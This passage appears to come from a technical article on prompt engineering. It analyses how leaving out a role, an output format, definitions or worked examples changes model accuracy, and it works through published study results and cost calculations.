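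The writing gains are also modest. Hu and colleagues report that detailed roles helped in five of the eight MT-Bench categories, including writing. But matching the role to the category raised Qwen's writing score by only 0.1 and lowered Llama's and Mistral's. Each category has just ten questions. Mistral, supposedly the least sensitive model, had the largest drop in overall MT-Bench score.

The safety results are more consistent, but they came from a "safety monitor" role whose full description includes a rule to hold firm boundaries against harmful content. On one test of 79 attempts to get around a model's safeguards, the full description added 14 refusals, and the sentence "You are a safety monitor" on its own added seven, so the label alone accounted for about half of the gain. The tests contained only harmful requests, so they don't show whether the role also made the models refuse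 harmless ones.

The larger effects in Llama follow from how an omission effect works. Suppose two models both give cautious answers 60 percent of the time without a role. A role that calls for caution raises this to 70 percent in a model that follows instructions loosely and to 95 percent in one that follows them closely. If the user accepts 90 percent of cautious answers and 40 percent of the others, the omission effects are

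$$(0.70-0.60)\times(0.90-0.40) = 0.05$$

$$(0.95-0.60)\times(0.90-0.40) = 0.175$$

Leaving out the role lowers the score by 5 points with the first model and 17.5 with the second. The second model's score drops further because it gains more from having the role, not because it does worse than the first without it. A model that ignored roles would lose nothing when they were left out. Training can reduce the loss by making the model's default behavior more cautious, but making the model more willing to follow instructions doesn't do that by itself.

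### When a role is relevant

The studies measured different properties, so they disagree less than it seems from their titles. If a user only needs the correct answer to a factual question, an expert role has low relevance and is usually safe to delete. If the standard includes tone, depth or willingness to answer, deleting the role may raise or lower the acceptance rate, depending on what the user wants. For example, a role that improves an answer to a worried patient may worsen a plain explanation of interest rates.

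Even then, the role may not be the best instruction to keep. It changes several properties at once, and the user may want only one of them. *A Tutorial on Prompt Engineering* suggests checking whether the role specifies what to pay attention to, which criteria to judge by and what to be responsible for. If it specifies none of these, as with "You are an experienced customer-service analyst", it is probably decorative. If the manager wants the summaries to point out legal risks, they can ask for this directly with "Mention any threat of legal action", and a tester can check whether the summaries comply.

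## Leaving out the format

Leaving out a role rarely makes an output unusable, but leaving out the format can, because the output may go to software. A manager can read a complaint summary in bullets, prose or a table, while a program usually accepts only the layout its developer planned for.

### A person and a program reading the same output

Suppose the company wants its summaries in JSON, which labels each piece of data so that other software can find it. For the complaint about the kettle, the output might be:

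`{"problem": "cracked lid", "refund_promised": true, "amount": 45}`

If the prompt asks for JSON but leaves out "Return only the JSON", the model may put a sentence above it, such as "Here is the summary you asked for." A manager would skip that sentence, but a program that passes the whole output to a JSON parser would get an error at the first letter, and the refund would not reach the company's database.

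| Output | Manager | Program that expects only JSON |
|---|---|---|
| JSON alone | Readable, if ugly | Works |
| One sentence, then the same JSON | Readable | Fails |
| Three bullet points with the same facts | Readable | Fails |

Suppose 95 percent of the summaries have the right facts, and the model adds a sentence in 20 percent of runs when the instruction is left out. The manager accepts 95 percent of the summaries either way, so the omission effect is zero. The program accepts 95 percent with the instruction and 0.8 × 0.95 = 76 percent without it, an omission effect of 19 points. The developer could recover most of that difference without changing the prompt, by having the program discard everything before the first brace and after the last. How much a format instruction matters therefore depends partly on how tolerant the software is.

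A model cannot infer that a company's database has a field called "refund_promised", so the 70.7 percent rate that Yang and colleagues found for unstated format requirements does not apply to a case like this.

### A format the model can produce but does not choose

The experiments by Zhang and colleagues include a clear case of a default that did not match the task. They compared six prompt-optimization methods, which automatically write candidate prompts, test them and keep the ones that score well. Each method tried about 100 candidates on 20 training questions, and the researchers then scored its final prompt on 100 other questions. They ran each method three times on each of four tasks, for a total of 72 runs on Claude Haiku 4.5.

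In 49 percent of the runs, the optimized prompt scored below the plain prompt it was supposed to improve on. That is about what a coin toss would give (p = 0.91). The results differed sharply between tasks, however:

| Task | Plain prompt | Best method | Average gain over the six methods |
|---|---|---|---|
| HelpSteer2 | 68.0 | 74.8 | +4.8 |
| Feedback-Bench | 82.4 | 83.5 | −0.2 |
| WildBench | 68.9 | 69.6 | −0.8 |
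| XSum | 76.0 | 76.6 | −0.2 |

All six methods improved the average score on HelpSteer2, where the model must evaluate text against a structured rubric and give its verdict in JSON. Claude Haiku could do this when prompted to, but by default it wrote unstructured prose. The methods that scored at least 74 points all independently produced the same structure. The other three tasks accept free-form text, which the model writes by default, so a better prompt could improve the results only slightly.

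The 49 percent failure rate includes HelpSteer2, so it understates how often optimization failed on the other three tasks. If none of the 35 failed runs were on HelpSteer2, the failure rate on the other three was 35 out of 54, or 65 percent.

The successful prompts on HelpSteer2 added the rubric and the JSON instruction together, along with other wording the methods had found, so the 6.8-point gain can't be attributed to the JSON instruction alone. The gain also depended on the model. On Amazon's cheaper Nova Lite, the plain prompt scored 70.7 on HelpSteer2, higher than it did on Claude Haiku, and only one of the six methods improved on it, by 2.1 points.

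### Whether 20 questions can support a 2-point threshold

Zhang and colleagues propose a quick test of whether a prompt is worth optimizing. The developer writes 10 to 20 candidate prompts and compares them with the plain prompt on 20 questions that were not used to write them. If the best candidate beats the plain prompt by more than 2 points, the task probably has a structure that the model can produce but does not produce by default. Otherwise, the developer keeps the plain prompt. The test takes about ten minutes and costs about $5.

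In their data, the threshold separates HelpSteer2, where the best gain was 6.8 points, from the other three tasks, where the best gains were 0.6 to 1.1 points. But those gains come from the full optimization runs, which used 100 test questions and three repeats, and four tasks are very few for choosing a threshold. Zhang and colleagues blame many of the failed runs on noise in scores from 20 questions.

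A rough calculation shows the problem. Suppose all the prompts are equally good, and that the difference between two prompts' scores on one question has a standard deviation of 10 points. The standard error of their average difference over 20 questions is then 10/√20, or 2.2 points, which is already more than the threshold. Picking the best of 15 candidates makes matters worse, because the highest of 15 random values typically lies 1.74 standard deviations above their mean. The expected gain of the best candidate is

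$$1.74 \times \frac{10/\sqrt{2}}{\sqrt{20}} \approx 2.7 \text{ points}$$

where dividing by $\sqrt{2}$ converts the spread of a difference into the spread of one prompt's score. Under these assumptions, the test would report a worthwhile gain about two times in three when there was none. With 200 questions, the expected gain from chance falls to about 0.9 points, and the false alarm rate to 2 or 3 percent.

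Twenty questions are enough to notice a gap as large as the one on HelpSteer2, particularly if the developer then checks the winning prompt on new questions. They are too few to distinguish a 2-point gain from none. If each answer is scored right or wrong, one question is worth 5 points, so a 2-point difference cannot occur. Someone who suspects that a format instruction is missing can also skip the search, write one prompt that states the required format, and compare it with the existing prompt.

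### Worse reasoning or lost answers

Meincke and colleagues tested the omission of a format instruction more directly. Their standard prompt for the graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond ended by telling the model to respond in the form "The correct answer is (insert answer here)". Deleting that line lowered the scores more as the standard got stricter:

| Right answers needed out of 100 | GPT-4o, loss without the line | GPT-4o mini, loss without the line |
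|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.6 points | 12.1 points |
| 90 | 5.6 points | 10.1 points |
| 51 | 1.5 points | −1.5 points |

Deleting the line reduced the number of questions that the models answered correctly in every run or nearly every run. The number they answered correctly in most runs, somewhat under half of the total, did not change significantly.

The drop could mean that the models reasoned less reliably. Without a set answer format, a model may write a longer explanation, which has more places to differ from run to run. The drop could also mean that the scoring program sometimes missed correct answers in free text. Meincke and colleagues do not describe how they extracted the answers, so we cannot tell these explanations apart from their results.

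Very few extraction errors would have been enough. With the line, GPT-4o got about 30.1 percent of the questions right in all 100 runs, and without it about 21.5 percent. If the program missed a correct answer in just 0.34 percent of runs, spread evenly over the questions, the chance that a question kept a perfect record would be

$$0.9966^{100} \approx 0.71$$

and 0.71 × 30.1 is 21.4 percent. One missed answer in about 300 runs could therefore account for the whole loss, while leaving the majority score almost untouched. The result is good evidence that the format line mattered to the pipeline of model and scorer, but not that the models understood the science any less without it. A tester can settle the question by saving the raw outputs and having a person read those that the program marked wrong.

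### When asking for a format lowers quality

Meincke and colleagues had some reason to expect their scores to rise when they deleted the line. *Let Me Speak Freely?* (2024) had reported that models reasoned less well when they had to answer in formats such as JSON. Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) measured this loss in more detail in *The Format Tax*. They define the format tax as performance with free-form output minus performance with a required format, so a positive tax means the model does better without the format instruction. The omission effect is the same difference with the opposite sign.

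They tested six open models, with 3 to 32 billion parameters, and four available only through an API. The tasks were competition mathematics, the GPQA science questions, logic puzzles and open-ended writing. The formats were JSON, Markdown, XML (which encloses each piece of data in named tags) and LaTeX. On the three reasoning tasks, they gave credit for a correct answer even if its format was wrong. The table shows the average accuracy on those tasks for seven of the ten models.

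| Model | Free-form accuracy | Change when the prompt asked for a format | Change when software also enforced it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B (open) | 67.1% | −5.8 | −8.0 |
| Qwen3 8B (open) | 62.5% | −6.6 | −8.7 |
| Olmo 3.1 32B (open) | 72.7% | −0.9 | −2.3 |
| GPT-5 nano | 61.9% | −5.2 | −8.0 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 70.8% | +2.5 | −15.9 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 78.6% | +1.2 | +1.6 (JSON only) |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 72.9% | +2.5 | +4.3 (JSON only) |

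When the prompt asked for a format, all six open models and the older GPT-5 nano lost accuracy on average, while the three newer closed models lost none. Lee and colleagues could not determine why, because the companies do not publish their training methods. Three models are too few to represent closed models in general, but the result shows that a model can write JSON without reasoning any worse.

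Asking for LaTeX also lowered a judge model's scores for writing quality, by 4.8 to 15.7 points across the five models in that comparison. The scores barely changed when the judge read only the prose, without the LaTeX commands, so the writing itself had gotten worse.

About a third of the apparent loss in mathematics came from correct answers being scored as wrong. Lee and colleagues first used a scoring program that rejected "10%" when the reference answer was "10", and "x = 3, x = 5, x = 7" when it was "3,5,7". When they replaced the program with an LLM judge, the average loss fell from 10.1 to 6.6 points.

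The remaining loss may come from shorter reasoning. Structured answers were shorter than free-form ones in 71 percent of the comparisons. Answers were most likely to change from right to wrong when the format made them much shorter or much longer, and least likely when their length stayed about the same. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that a model asked for JSON sometimes skips reasoning steps it would otherwise have written out.

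Leaving out the format can also make results worse. Without a format to follow, Olmo 3.1 answered 16 percent of the logic puzzles with a guess and no reasoning. A template with a required reasoning field prevented this. GPT-5.4 nano also scored higher on the puzzles with each of the four formats than with none, by 7 to 14 points when the prompt requested the format but nothing enforced it. In these cases, the format instruction was also an instruction to reason.

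### Reasoning first, formatting second

Lee and colleagues' remedy is to use two requests. The first contains only the task, and the second asks the model to convert its finished answer to the required format. For the open models, this significantly improved accuracy in 42 of 72 combinations of model, task and format and significantly lowered it in two. The improvement averaged 6.8 points. Letting the model think at length before its visible answer produced a larger average gain, 9.2 points, but significantly lowered accuracy in 11 combinations.

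On the science questions, Qwen3 8B scored 5 points lower than its free-form baseline when it answered directly in a format, but 7 points higher with the two-step version. Converting an answer should not make it more accurate, so either the model corrected some answers during the second request or the scoring program missed some correct answers in the free text. If the program missed correct answers, the free-form baseline is too low and the true format tax on that test is higher than reported.

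The two-step version needs an extra request and roughly twice as many tokens. That may be worthwhile for a difficult calculation, but a complaint summary needs little reasoning, and Lee and colleagues expect smaller effects on simple extraction tasks.

Even where a format lowers accuracy, leaving it out only helps if the reader can do without it. Lee and colleagues' averages for the open models make it possible to estimate how many outputs each kind of reader could use:

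| Prompt | Right answers | Valid format | Usable by a person | Usable by a program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No format requested | 61.5% | none | 61.5% | 0% |
| Format requested | 57.3% | 55.7% | 57.3% | about 32% |
| Format requested and enforced | 55.7% | 92.2% | 55.7% | about 51% |

The last column is the share of right answers multiplied by the share of valid outputs, which assumes the two are independent. When a person reads the output, leaving out the format instruction works best. A program needs the instruction and also benefits from enforcing the format, even though enforcement lowers accuracy by another 1.6 points.

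### Why the studies disagree

Yuan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying the Impact of Structured Output Format on Large Language Models*, found that format had no statistically significant effect in 43 of 48 scenarios. They had GPT-4o do eight reasoning tasks in plain text, JSON, XML and YAML. They kept the content of the instructions the same across formats and repeated the comparison with several system prompts, so that the result would not depend on a quirk of one prompt.

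The 48 scenarios are 24 comparisons (eight tasks in three formats), each judged at two significance levels. Two of the 24 showed an effect at the 5 percent level, and three did at the 10 percent level. Chance alone would produce about 1.2 and 2.4, respectively. The effects also differed in direction. JSON lowered accuracy at tracking shuffled objects from 99.2 to 96.5 percent, while YAML raised accuracy at joining the last letters of words from 94.0 to 97.7 percent.

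However, at least one difference that counted as no effect was large. Accuracy on questions about running computer systems rose from 25 percent in plain text to 33 percent in JSON, with a p-value of 0.179. Yuan and colleagues also found that small models were more sensitive, with effects in 7 of 24 scenarios, and that OpenAI's reasoning model o3 was consistently unaffected. This agrees with Lee and colleagues' finding that the tax depends heavily on the model.

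Earlier disagreements about structured output may have come from the prompts. Yuan and colleagues report that Will Kurt repeated the experiments from *Let Me Speak Freely?* on the same datasets and found that structured output improved results. Kurt argued that the original prompts for structured and free-form answers were not equivalent. If only the free-form prompt encourages the model to show its reasoning, for example, the comparison measures the effect of that encouragement as well as the effect of JSON.

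Which format a prompt asks for can matter more than whether it asks for one. In *Format Matters*, Lepagnol, Ghannay and colleagues (2026) had 13 open models extract names and other details from text as JSON, XML or simple key-value pairs such as "amount: 45". They scored the results by F1, which combines the share of extracted items that are correct with the share of correct items that the model found. F1 differed by 2 to 46 points between formats, depending on the model and dataset. *Lost in Formatting* (2026) also found very large differences in some cases across more than 280 extraction experiments, and no format was always best.

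A prompt that asks for "structured output" without naming a format leaves the model to use its default, which may not be the format in which it is most accurate. Lepagnol and colleagues suggest trying each format on a small set of examples before choosing. The warning about noise applies here too, since a small set is enough to detect a 46-point difference but not a 2-point one.

### Moving the format from the prompt to the interface

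A developer can also leave the format instruction out of the prompt and still get the format. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* describes how to put a schema in a separate setting of a request to Claude. A schema is a formal description of the data that gives each field's name and type and lists which fields are required. In Anthropic's example, the only instruction in the prompt is to extract the key information from an email. The schema specifies a name, an email address, the plan the customer is interested in, and a true-or-false value for whether they requested a demo. Anthropic released the feature in public beta in November 2025 and made it generally available for some models in February 2026.

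The software enforces the schema through constrained decoding. Before it picks each token, it rules out every token that would break the schema and rescales the probabilities of the rest:

$$p_{\text{enforced}}(x) = \frac{p(x)}{\sum_{y \text{ valid}} p(y)} \quad \text{for each valid token } x$$

Suppose the model would begin its output with "Here" 60 percent of the time, with an opening brace 30 percent and with "The" 10 percent. If the schema requires a brace, the brace's probability becomes 0.3/0.3, or 1, and the introductory sentence that broke the program can no longer appear. In the earlier formula, enforcing the schema raises the share of outputs in the requested format to nearly 1, whatever the model's default.

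OpenAI's *Structured Outputs* lists simpler prompting as a benefit, because developers no longer need strongly worded instructions to get a consistent format. It also distinguishes the feature from the older JSON mode, which ensures valid JSON but not the right fields. For example, `{"summary": "The kettle's lid was cracked."}` is valid JSON, but a program that reads the `refund_promised` field would not find it.

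Developers who run open models themselves have more reason to be careful about deleting the instruction. Lee and colleagues left out of their experiment the condition in which software enforced a format that the prompt never mentioned, because the output was incoherent. Enforcement can also go wrong when the prompt does describe the format. GPT-5.4 nano's accuracy on mathematics problems fell by 59 points when software forced it to answer in XML, because the model filled the answer field with remarks about solving the problem instead of solving it. Its accuracy rose by 2 points with enforced JSON. Lee and colleagues suspect that OpenAI trained the model on enforced JSON but not on other enforced formats.

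### What enforcement does not guarantee

According to OpenAI, the output may still not match the schema if the model refuses a request for safety reasons or reaches its token limit before finishing. A program therefore has to check for both before it reads the data. OpenAI and Anthropic support only part of the schema language, so some requirements may have to stay in the prompt or be checked afterward.

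An output in a valid format can still have the wrong contents. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula and colleagues, 2026) gave 21 models a text, a question and a schema, and checked every value in their answers. GPT-5.4, which had the highest overall score, matched the schema 99.3 percent of the time, but only 79.8 percent of its values were exactly right, and only 46.9 percent of its outputs had no errors. In one example, a model listed a person's occupation as "American country music artist" when the source supported only "country music artist".

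The standard was strict enough to count "United States" as wrong when the expected answer was "American", though many users would accept it. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) uses a somewhat more lenient comparison that ignores capitals, spacing and punctuation. The right choice again depends on who or what reads the answer. A manager will understand either wording, but a program that looks up "American" in a list may fail to match "United States".

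Enforcing the schema does little to prevent wrong values. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) tested enforcement on tool calls, which are structured requests for another program to do something. The Llama and Mistral models already produced valid calls every time, and enforcement changed their accuracy by 0.0 points. A valid call can still name the wrong function or contain the wrong arguments.

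Large schemas are harder still. *ExtractBench* (Ferguson, Pennington and colleagues, 2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, on filling in schemas from PDF documents. In one domain, 90 percent of the outputs were valid but only 12.5 percent of the fields passed. With a 369-field schema for financial reports, no model produced a valid output.

Enforcing a format can even hide a problem that free text would have shown. Suppose a customer writes that an agent "would see what could be done about the money", and the schema allows only true or false for "refund_promised". If the model would have written "unclear" 70 percent of the time, "true" 20 percent and "false" 10 percent, under enforcement it writes "true" 67 percent of the time and "false" 33 percent. The database then records a definite answer even though the model would usually have written "unclear". Adding "unclear"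 to the permitted values solves this.

A schema can also serve as an instruction about content. Because "refund_promised" is a required field, the model has to address refunds in every summary, even if the developer deletes the refund rule from the prompt. In a test of that deletion, the omission effect might well be close to zero. If another developer later removed the field because the database no longer needed it, the summaries could start leaving out refunds again, even though nobody had changed the prompt.

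## Leaving out definitions, context and examples

A schema specifies where a value goes, but the model still has to determine the value. If the company counts store credit as a refund, for example, the model can't infer that from a field called "refund_promised". Definitions, background and worked examples supply such information, so deleting them can change the answer.

Çelebi and Penczynski tested such omissions in detail, using three codebooks from experimental economics. A codebook is a set of instructions for human annotators on how to sort texts into categories.

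| Task | Texts | Categories |
|---|---|---|
| Promises | 1,494 players' contributions to chats in an investment game | promise or empty talk |
| Voting game | 493 messages | level of strategic thinking, 0 to 3 |
| Coordination games | 851 messages | level of strategic thinking, 0 to 5 |

They divided each codebook into category definitions, background on the experiment, worked examples and, for the two strategic tasks, an explanation of the theory. The definitions appeared either in full or as a single line. The background and the theory appeared in full, at two shorter lengths, or not at all. Testing every combination took 8 prompts for promises and 32 for each strategic task. They also added examples, turned on the models' reasoning, and varied layout, role and wording at the lowest and highest levels of content.

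In March and April 2026, they sent about 703,000 requests to four models: GPT 5.4, the smaller GPT 5.4-nano, and two open Qwen 3.5 models with 397 billion and 9 billion parameters. Every prompt specified the output format and permitted labels, so even the shortest prompts were more complete than the minimal ones that Pecher and colleagues used.

### A familiar concept and an unfamiliar one

The table shows accuracy with a one-line instruction, and then with the full definitions, background and theory. Neither prompt includes examples.

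| Model | Promises | Voting game | Coordination games |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.4 | 73.2% → 74.2% | 47.4% → 81.3% | 49.6% → 81.0% |
| GPT 5.4-nano | 60.9% → 64.3% | 52.5% → 70.2% | 53.1% → 68.9% |
| Qwen 3.5 397B | 70.5% → 66.2% | 50.1% → 83.0% | 43.6% → 74.6% |
| Qwen 3.5 9B | 64.1% → 63.3% | 53.1% → 70.8% | 38.8% → 64.4% |

Cutting the prompt to one line lowered GPT 5.4's score by 1 point on promise classification and by 33.9 points on the voting game. Çelebi and Penczynski call promise classification "recognition-heavy" because the model mostly has to connect a label with a concept it learned in pretraining. They call the strategic tasks "learning-heavy" because the model has to learn the categories from the prompt.

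The voting game shows why. Several teams try to guess whether an urn is red or blue. Each team draws one ball, which matches the urn's color two-thirds of the time, and then votes. The group's guess is red only if every team votes red. A level-0 player chooses at random, and a level-1 player votes for the color of the ball. A level-2 player assumes that the other teams are level-1 and works out the best response.

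Suppose there are three teams and one of them draws a blue ball. If it votes blue, the group guesses blue and is right two-thirds of the time. If it votes red and the others follow their own balls, the group is right with probability

$$\tfrac{2}{3}\times\tfrac{8}{9} + \tfrac{1}{3}\times\tfrac{4}{9} = \tfrac{20}{27} \approx 0.74$$

The 8/9 is the chance that at least one other team has a blue ball if the urn is blue, and the 4/9 is the chance that both have red balls if it is red. A player who argues for red while holding a blue ball may therefore be reasoning at level 2. A level-3 player expects the others to think this way and votes for the color of their own ball, as a level-1 player does. The annotator can't tell levels 1 and 3 apart by the vote alone, so they have to know which arguments to look for.

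The phrase "level of strategic thinking" conveys almost none of this. In an earlier paper, *Using LLMs for Classification of Text Messages from Experiments*, Çelebi and Penczynski (2025) found that GPT-4 could explain both the general theory and the voting game when asked, but couldn't combine them to define the levels correctly for this game. GPT 5.4 is much newer, but it scored 47.4 percent with the one-line prompt, slightly below the 49 percent it would have scored by calling every message level 1.

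A familiar word can still mean something other than what the user has in mind. The 2025 paper also used 38 messages that earlier researchers had given to two groups of annotators. One group counted a message as a promise only if it certainly was one, and the other counted any statement of intent. Without a definition, GPT-4 agreed with the strict group on 87 percent of the messages and with the loose group on 74 percent. With the matching definition in the prompt, agreement rose to 97 and 87 percent. The sample is tiny, and the initial 13-point gap between the groups is only five messages, but GPT-4's default seems to have been closer to the strict meaning, so someone who wanted the loose one would have had more reason to include a definition.

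### When examples can replace definitions

Adding the codebooks' worked examples shows how far one kind of content can make up for the loss of another. These are the results for GPT 5.4:

| Prompt | Promises | Voting game | Coordination games |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 73.2% | 47.4% | 49.6% |
| Definitions, background and theory | 74.2% | 81.3% | 81.0% |
| One line and examples | 89.8% | 84.8% | 70.0% |
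| All of these | 88.2% | 84.0% | 81.7% |

In the voting game, 13 examples added 37.4 points to the one-line prompt but only 2.6 to the full one, a gain that was not statistically significant. This is a real case of masking. Starting from the complete prompt, a tester could delete the examples or cut everything else to one line, and accuracy would hardly change either way. Doing both would lower it by 36.6 points. The interaction is

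$$84.0 - 81.3 - 84.8 + 47.4 = -34.7$$

In the coordination games, the examples were a poorer substitute for the definitions, background and theory, which still added 11.6 points when the examples were present. The codebook has only five examples for six levels, so they can't illustrate every level.

For promises, the examples added 14.0 points even to the full prompt. This may be because some of the codebook's rules appear only in its examples. The codebook counts a message as a promise if it gives the other players reason to expect a certain course of action. "Let's do 200" seems to meet that definition, but the examples label it as empty talk. They label the reply "let's do it", after another player has asked "200?", as a promise. They also show that an agreement doesn't count if the player later backs out of it. Deleting the examples therefore removed requirements as well as illustrations.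 GPT-4 also gained 14 points from the examples in the 2025 paper.

Adding examples to a full prompt helped most for promises, which had about ten examples per category, and least for the coordination games, which had about one. Çelebi and Penczynski note that they can't separate the effect of the number of examples from that of the task.

The effect of the background also depended on whether the prompt included the theory. In the voting game with one-line definitions, the theory helped by itself, while the background by itself either lowered accuracy or raised it only slightly. Once the theory was present, the background helped too. This makes sense, because a description of urns and balls is little use if the prompt doesn't explain what a level is. With the full definitions, neither made much difference to the two larger models. The smaller models did best with full definitions and little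 or no background, so a shorter prompt was better for them as long as it kept those definitions.

### Whether more reasoning can fill the gap

A model that reasons before answering might work out what the prompt leaves out. For GPT 5.4, this depended on the task:

| Prompt, without examples | Promises | Voting game | Coordination games |
|---|---|---|---|
| One line | 73.2% | 47.4% | 49.6% |
| One line, with reasoning | 82.7% | 35.9% | 69.3% |
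| Full | 74.2% | 81.3% | 81.0% |
| Full, with reasoning | 73.0% | 82.5% | 81.0% |

Reasoning recovered almost two-thirds of the missing accuracy in the coordination games, but in the voting game it lowered accuracy by another 11.5 points. A model can reason from what it knows, but it can't deduce some of the codebook's rules because they are conventions. For example, the codebook treats "Play red, trust me!" as probably level 1, because it shows some understanding of the task. A model that reasons without these rules may settle on its own definition of each level and apply it consistently, producing the wrong labels.

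On promises, reasoning improved results with the one-line prompt but not with the full one, so the full prompt ended up 9.7 points behind. The broad definition may again be the cause, if the model followed it more literally than the annotators did.

Raising GPT 5.4's reasoning effort didn't significantly improve its accuracy either, at any step from low to extra-high. Adding the examples cost about as much as low-effort reasoning but raised accuracy on the strategic tasks roughly ten times as much.

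Reasoning sometimes helped other models even with the full prompt. On promises, it added 6.5 to 9.4 points for the other three models. In the 2025 paper, asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy on the voting game from 84 to 91 percent when the prompt included examples, but made no difference without them.

### The role, the domain and the layout

Çelebi and Penczynski also tested giving the model a role, such as a behavioral economist with expertise in strategic reasoning, and adding a sentence that names the domain, such as "classify messages from a coordination game". On full prompts, the role alone had no significant effect on any model. The domain sentence alone raised GPT 5.4's accuracy by 2.9 points on promises and 3.6 on the coordination games, even though the rest of the prompt already described the game. The researchers suggest that the sentence gives the model a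 keyword to connect with its existing knowledge. Deleting such a sentence therefore counts as an omission rather than a surface variation.

The result for the role doesn't rule out a small effect. The researchers counted a difference as significant only if its p-value was below 0.001. If 8 percent of the labels differed between two prompts, accuracy would have to change by about 4 points on the 493 voting messages, or about 2.4 points on the 1,494 promise texts, to be significant.

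Changes in layout and framing mattered much more when the prompt had little content. The table counts the significant effects across all four models and three tasks:

| Change | One-line prompt | Full prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Layout | 12 of 48 | 2 of 48 |
| Role, domain sentence or both | 18 of 36 | 4 of 36 |

The smallest model, Qwen 3.5 9B, accounted for six of the 12 layout effects: four gains and two losses. Framing also didn't consistently help or hurt. With one-line prompts, it helped the smaller Qwen model in four of nine comparisons, while it hurt the larger Qwen model in four and helped it in one. Layout changes had significant effects on GPT 5.4 in three of 12 comparisons with one-line prompts and one of 12 with full prompts.

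### Does stability show that a prompt is complete?

Based on this pattern, Çelebi and Penczynski propose a way to tell whether a prompt contains enough information. The prompt is probably well specified if its results stay the same when someone changes its layout, framing or wording, and is probably missing something if they don't. An advantage of this test is that it requires no labeled texts. Their other results also fit the idea. Expanding the codebooks' explanations by 50 to 275 percent made no significant difference to GPT 5.4, and the raw codebooks, which included payment instructions for the annotators, worked about as well as the edited ones.

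The counts in the table make it possible to estimate how informative such a test is. Treat the full prompts as sufficient and the one-line prompts as insufficient, which is only roughly true for promises. A change of layout had no significant effect on 46 of 48 sufficient prompts, but also none on 36 of 48 insufficient ones. If a prompt is equally likely to be either, one harmless change raises the probability that it is sufficient from 50 percent to only

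$$\frac{46}{46+36} \approx 56\%$$

One significant change lowers it to 2/(2 + 12), or about 14 percent. Instability is therefore a useful warning, but its absence gives little reassurance. Comparing individual labels would be a more sensitive test, because label changes in opposite directions can cancel out in the overall accuracy.

The main problem with relying on stability is that a model can be consistently wrong. At most one of the four layout changes significantly affected GPT 5.4 with the full promise prompt, so the prompt would have passed the stability test, even though adding the missing examples would have raised accuracy by 14 points. Similarly, the programs that a model wrote for a vague request were sometimes all based on the same wrong reading of it.

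Halterman and Keith (2024), in *Codebook LLMs*, found one way such errors can arise. One political science project counts rallies in support of a person or issue as protests, and another excludes them. A model that relies on the everyday meaning of "protest" will ignore this difference. To test for this, they replaced the category names in a codebook on political violence with neutral ones such as "LABEL_1", or swapped the names while leaving the definitions in place. Two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, became less accurate in both tests, so they had been relying partly on the names. With another codebook, Mistral put a call for more education funding in the welfare category, although the definition explicitly excluded education.

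A model that makes little use of a definition will also be insensitive to its wording. These models' labels did change, however, when the researchers reordered the categories. Newer models follow definitions better, as GPT 5.4's gains on the strategic tasks show. But a definition can correct a term's everyday meaning only if the prompt includes it, and *Improving Alignment Between Human and Machine Codes* (2025) raises the same concern about psychology, where precise theoretical definitions may be rare in the training data.

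### Less favorable texts and codebooks

Çelebi and Penczynski describe their setting as a best case. The players were writing about games with fixed rules, so their vocabulary was narrow. The codebooks drew on formal theory and clearly separated the categories. The researchers could also describe the situation fully because they had designed the experiments. With a vaguer codebook, results may depend more on the prompt's layout and role.

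The researchers also scored the models only on texts that both annotators labeled the same way. According to the 2025 paper, the annotators agreed on about 90 percent of the promise chats and, after two chances to revise their labels, 93 percent of the voting messages. The excluded texts were probably the borderline ones, for which a detailed definition would matter most. The experiment may therefore overstate the models' accuracy on the full set of texts and understate how much the definitions help with promises.

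*Magic Words or Methodical Work?* (McLaren, Cross and colleagues, 2026) tested six open models, released between July 2024 and August 2025, on a more varied set of political texts. The models rated speakers' approval in European Union negotiations, judged whether speeches present the effects of climate change as near or distant, identified the tone of economic news, and sorted parliamentary speeches by topic. Every prompt included the definitions, so the experiment tested the effect of leaving out examples, a role or a request for step-by-step reasoning, but not the effect of leaving out definitions.

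Examples helped less reliably here than in the economics experiments. On average across the tasks, they raised DeepSeek R1's F1 score by about 0.05 but lowered GPT OSS's by 0.04 and Qwen 3's by 0.03, the two models that scored best without examples. On the climate task, examples raised DeepSeek R1's score from 0.39 to 0.68. On speech topics, they made several models slightly worse, perhaps because the definitions of the eight categories already contained most of what the examples could add. That would fit the substitution in the voting game.

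The results for roles conflict more directly with those of Çelebi and Penczynski. Adding an expert role to a prompt with both definitions and examples lowered Llama 3.1's score on the climate task from 0.57 to 0.23. Asking the same model to reason step by step raised it to 0.64. The same request lowered DeepSeek R1's score on economic news from 0.71 to 0.47.

Some of these swings may be noise, because McLaren and colleagues ran each condition only once, mostly at fairly high temperatures. The climate scores are especially unreliable. Only about 112 of the 1,037 sentences mention environmental impacts, and about 15 of those are in the "distant" category, which counts as much toward the score as much larger categories. The drop on economic news is harder to dismiss as noise, because that task has 420 texts and two categories of fairly similar size.

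Differences between the models may explain much of the disagreement about roles. Llama 3.1 came out in 2024, and the researchers ran it in a compressed form to save memory. Çelebi and Penczynski found that weaker models were more sensitive to how a prompt presents its content, but that including the full content removed most of that sensitivity. Full content evidently didn't have the same effect with Llama 3.1, so someone using an older open model can't assume that good definitions make the role irrelevant.

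## Deciding what to leave out and when to test again

A measured omission effect doesn't settle whether to delete an instruction. The company also has to compare what a failure costs with what a shorter prompt saves. For each call,

$$\text{net gain from deleting} = \text{tokens saved} \times \text{price per token} - \text{omission effect} \times \text{cost of a failure}$$

Suppose an instruction is 40 tokens long and the model costs $3 per million input tokens. Removing the instruction raises the failure rate by 1.5 percentage points, and each bad summary takes a manager six minutes to sort out, which costs $4 at $40 an hour. Removing it therefore saves about a hundredth of a cent per summary but adds an average of 6 cents in manager time. At 10,000 summaries a month, the company would save $1.20 on tokens and lose $600 in manager time.

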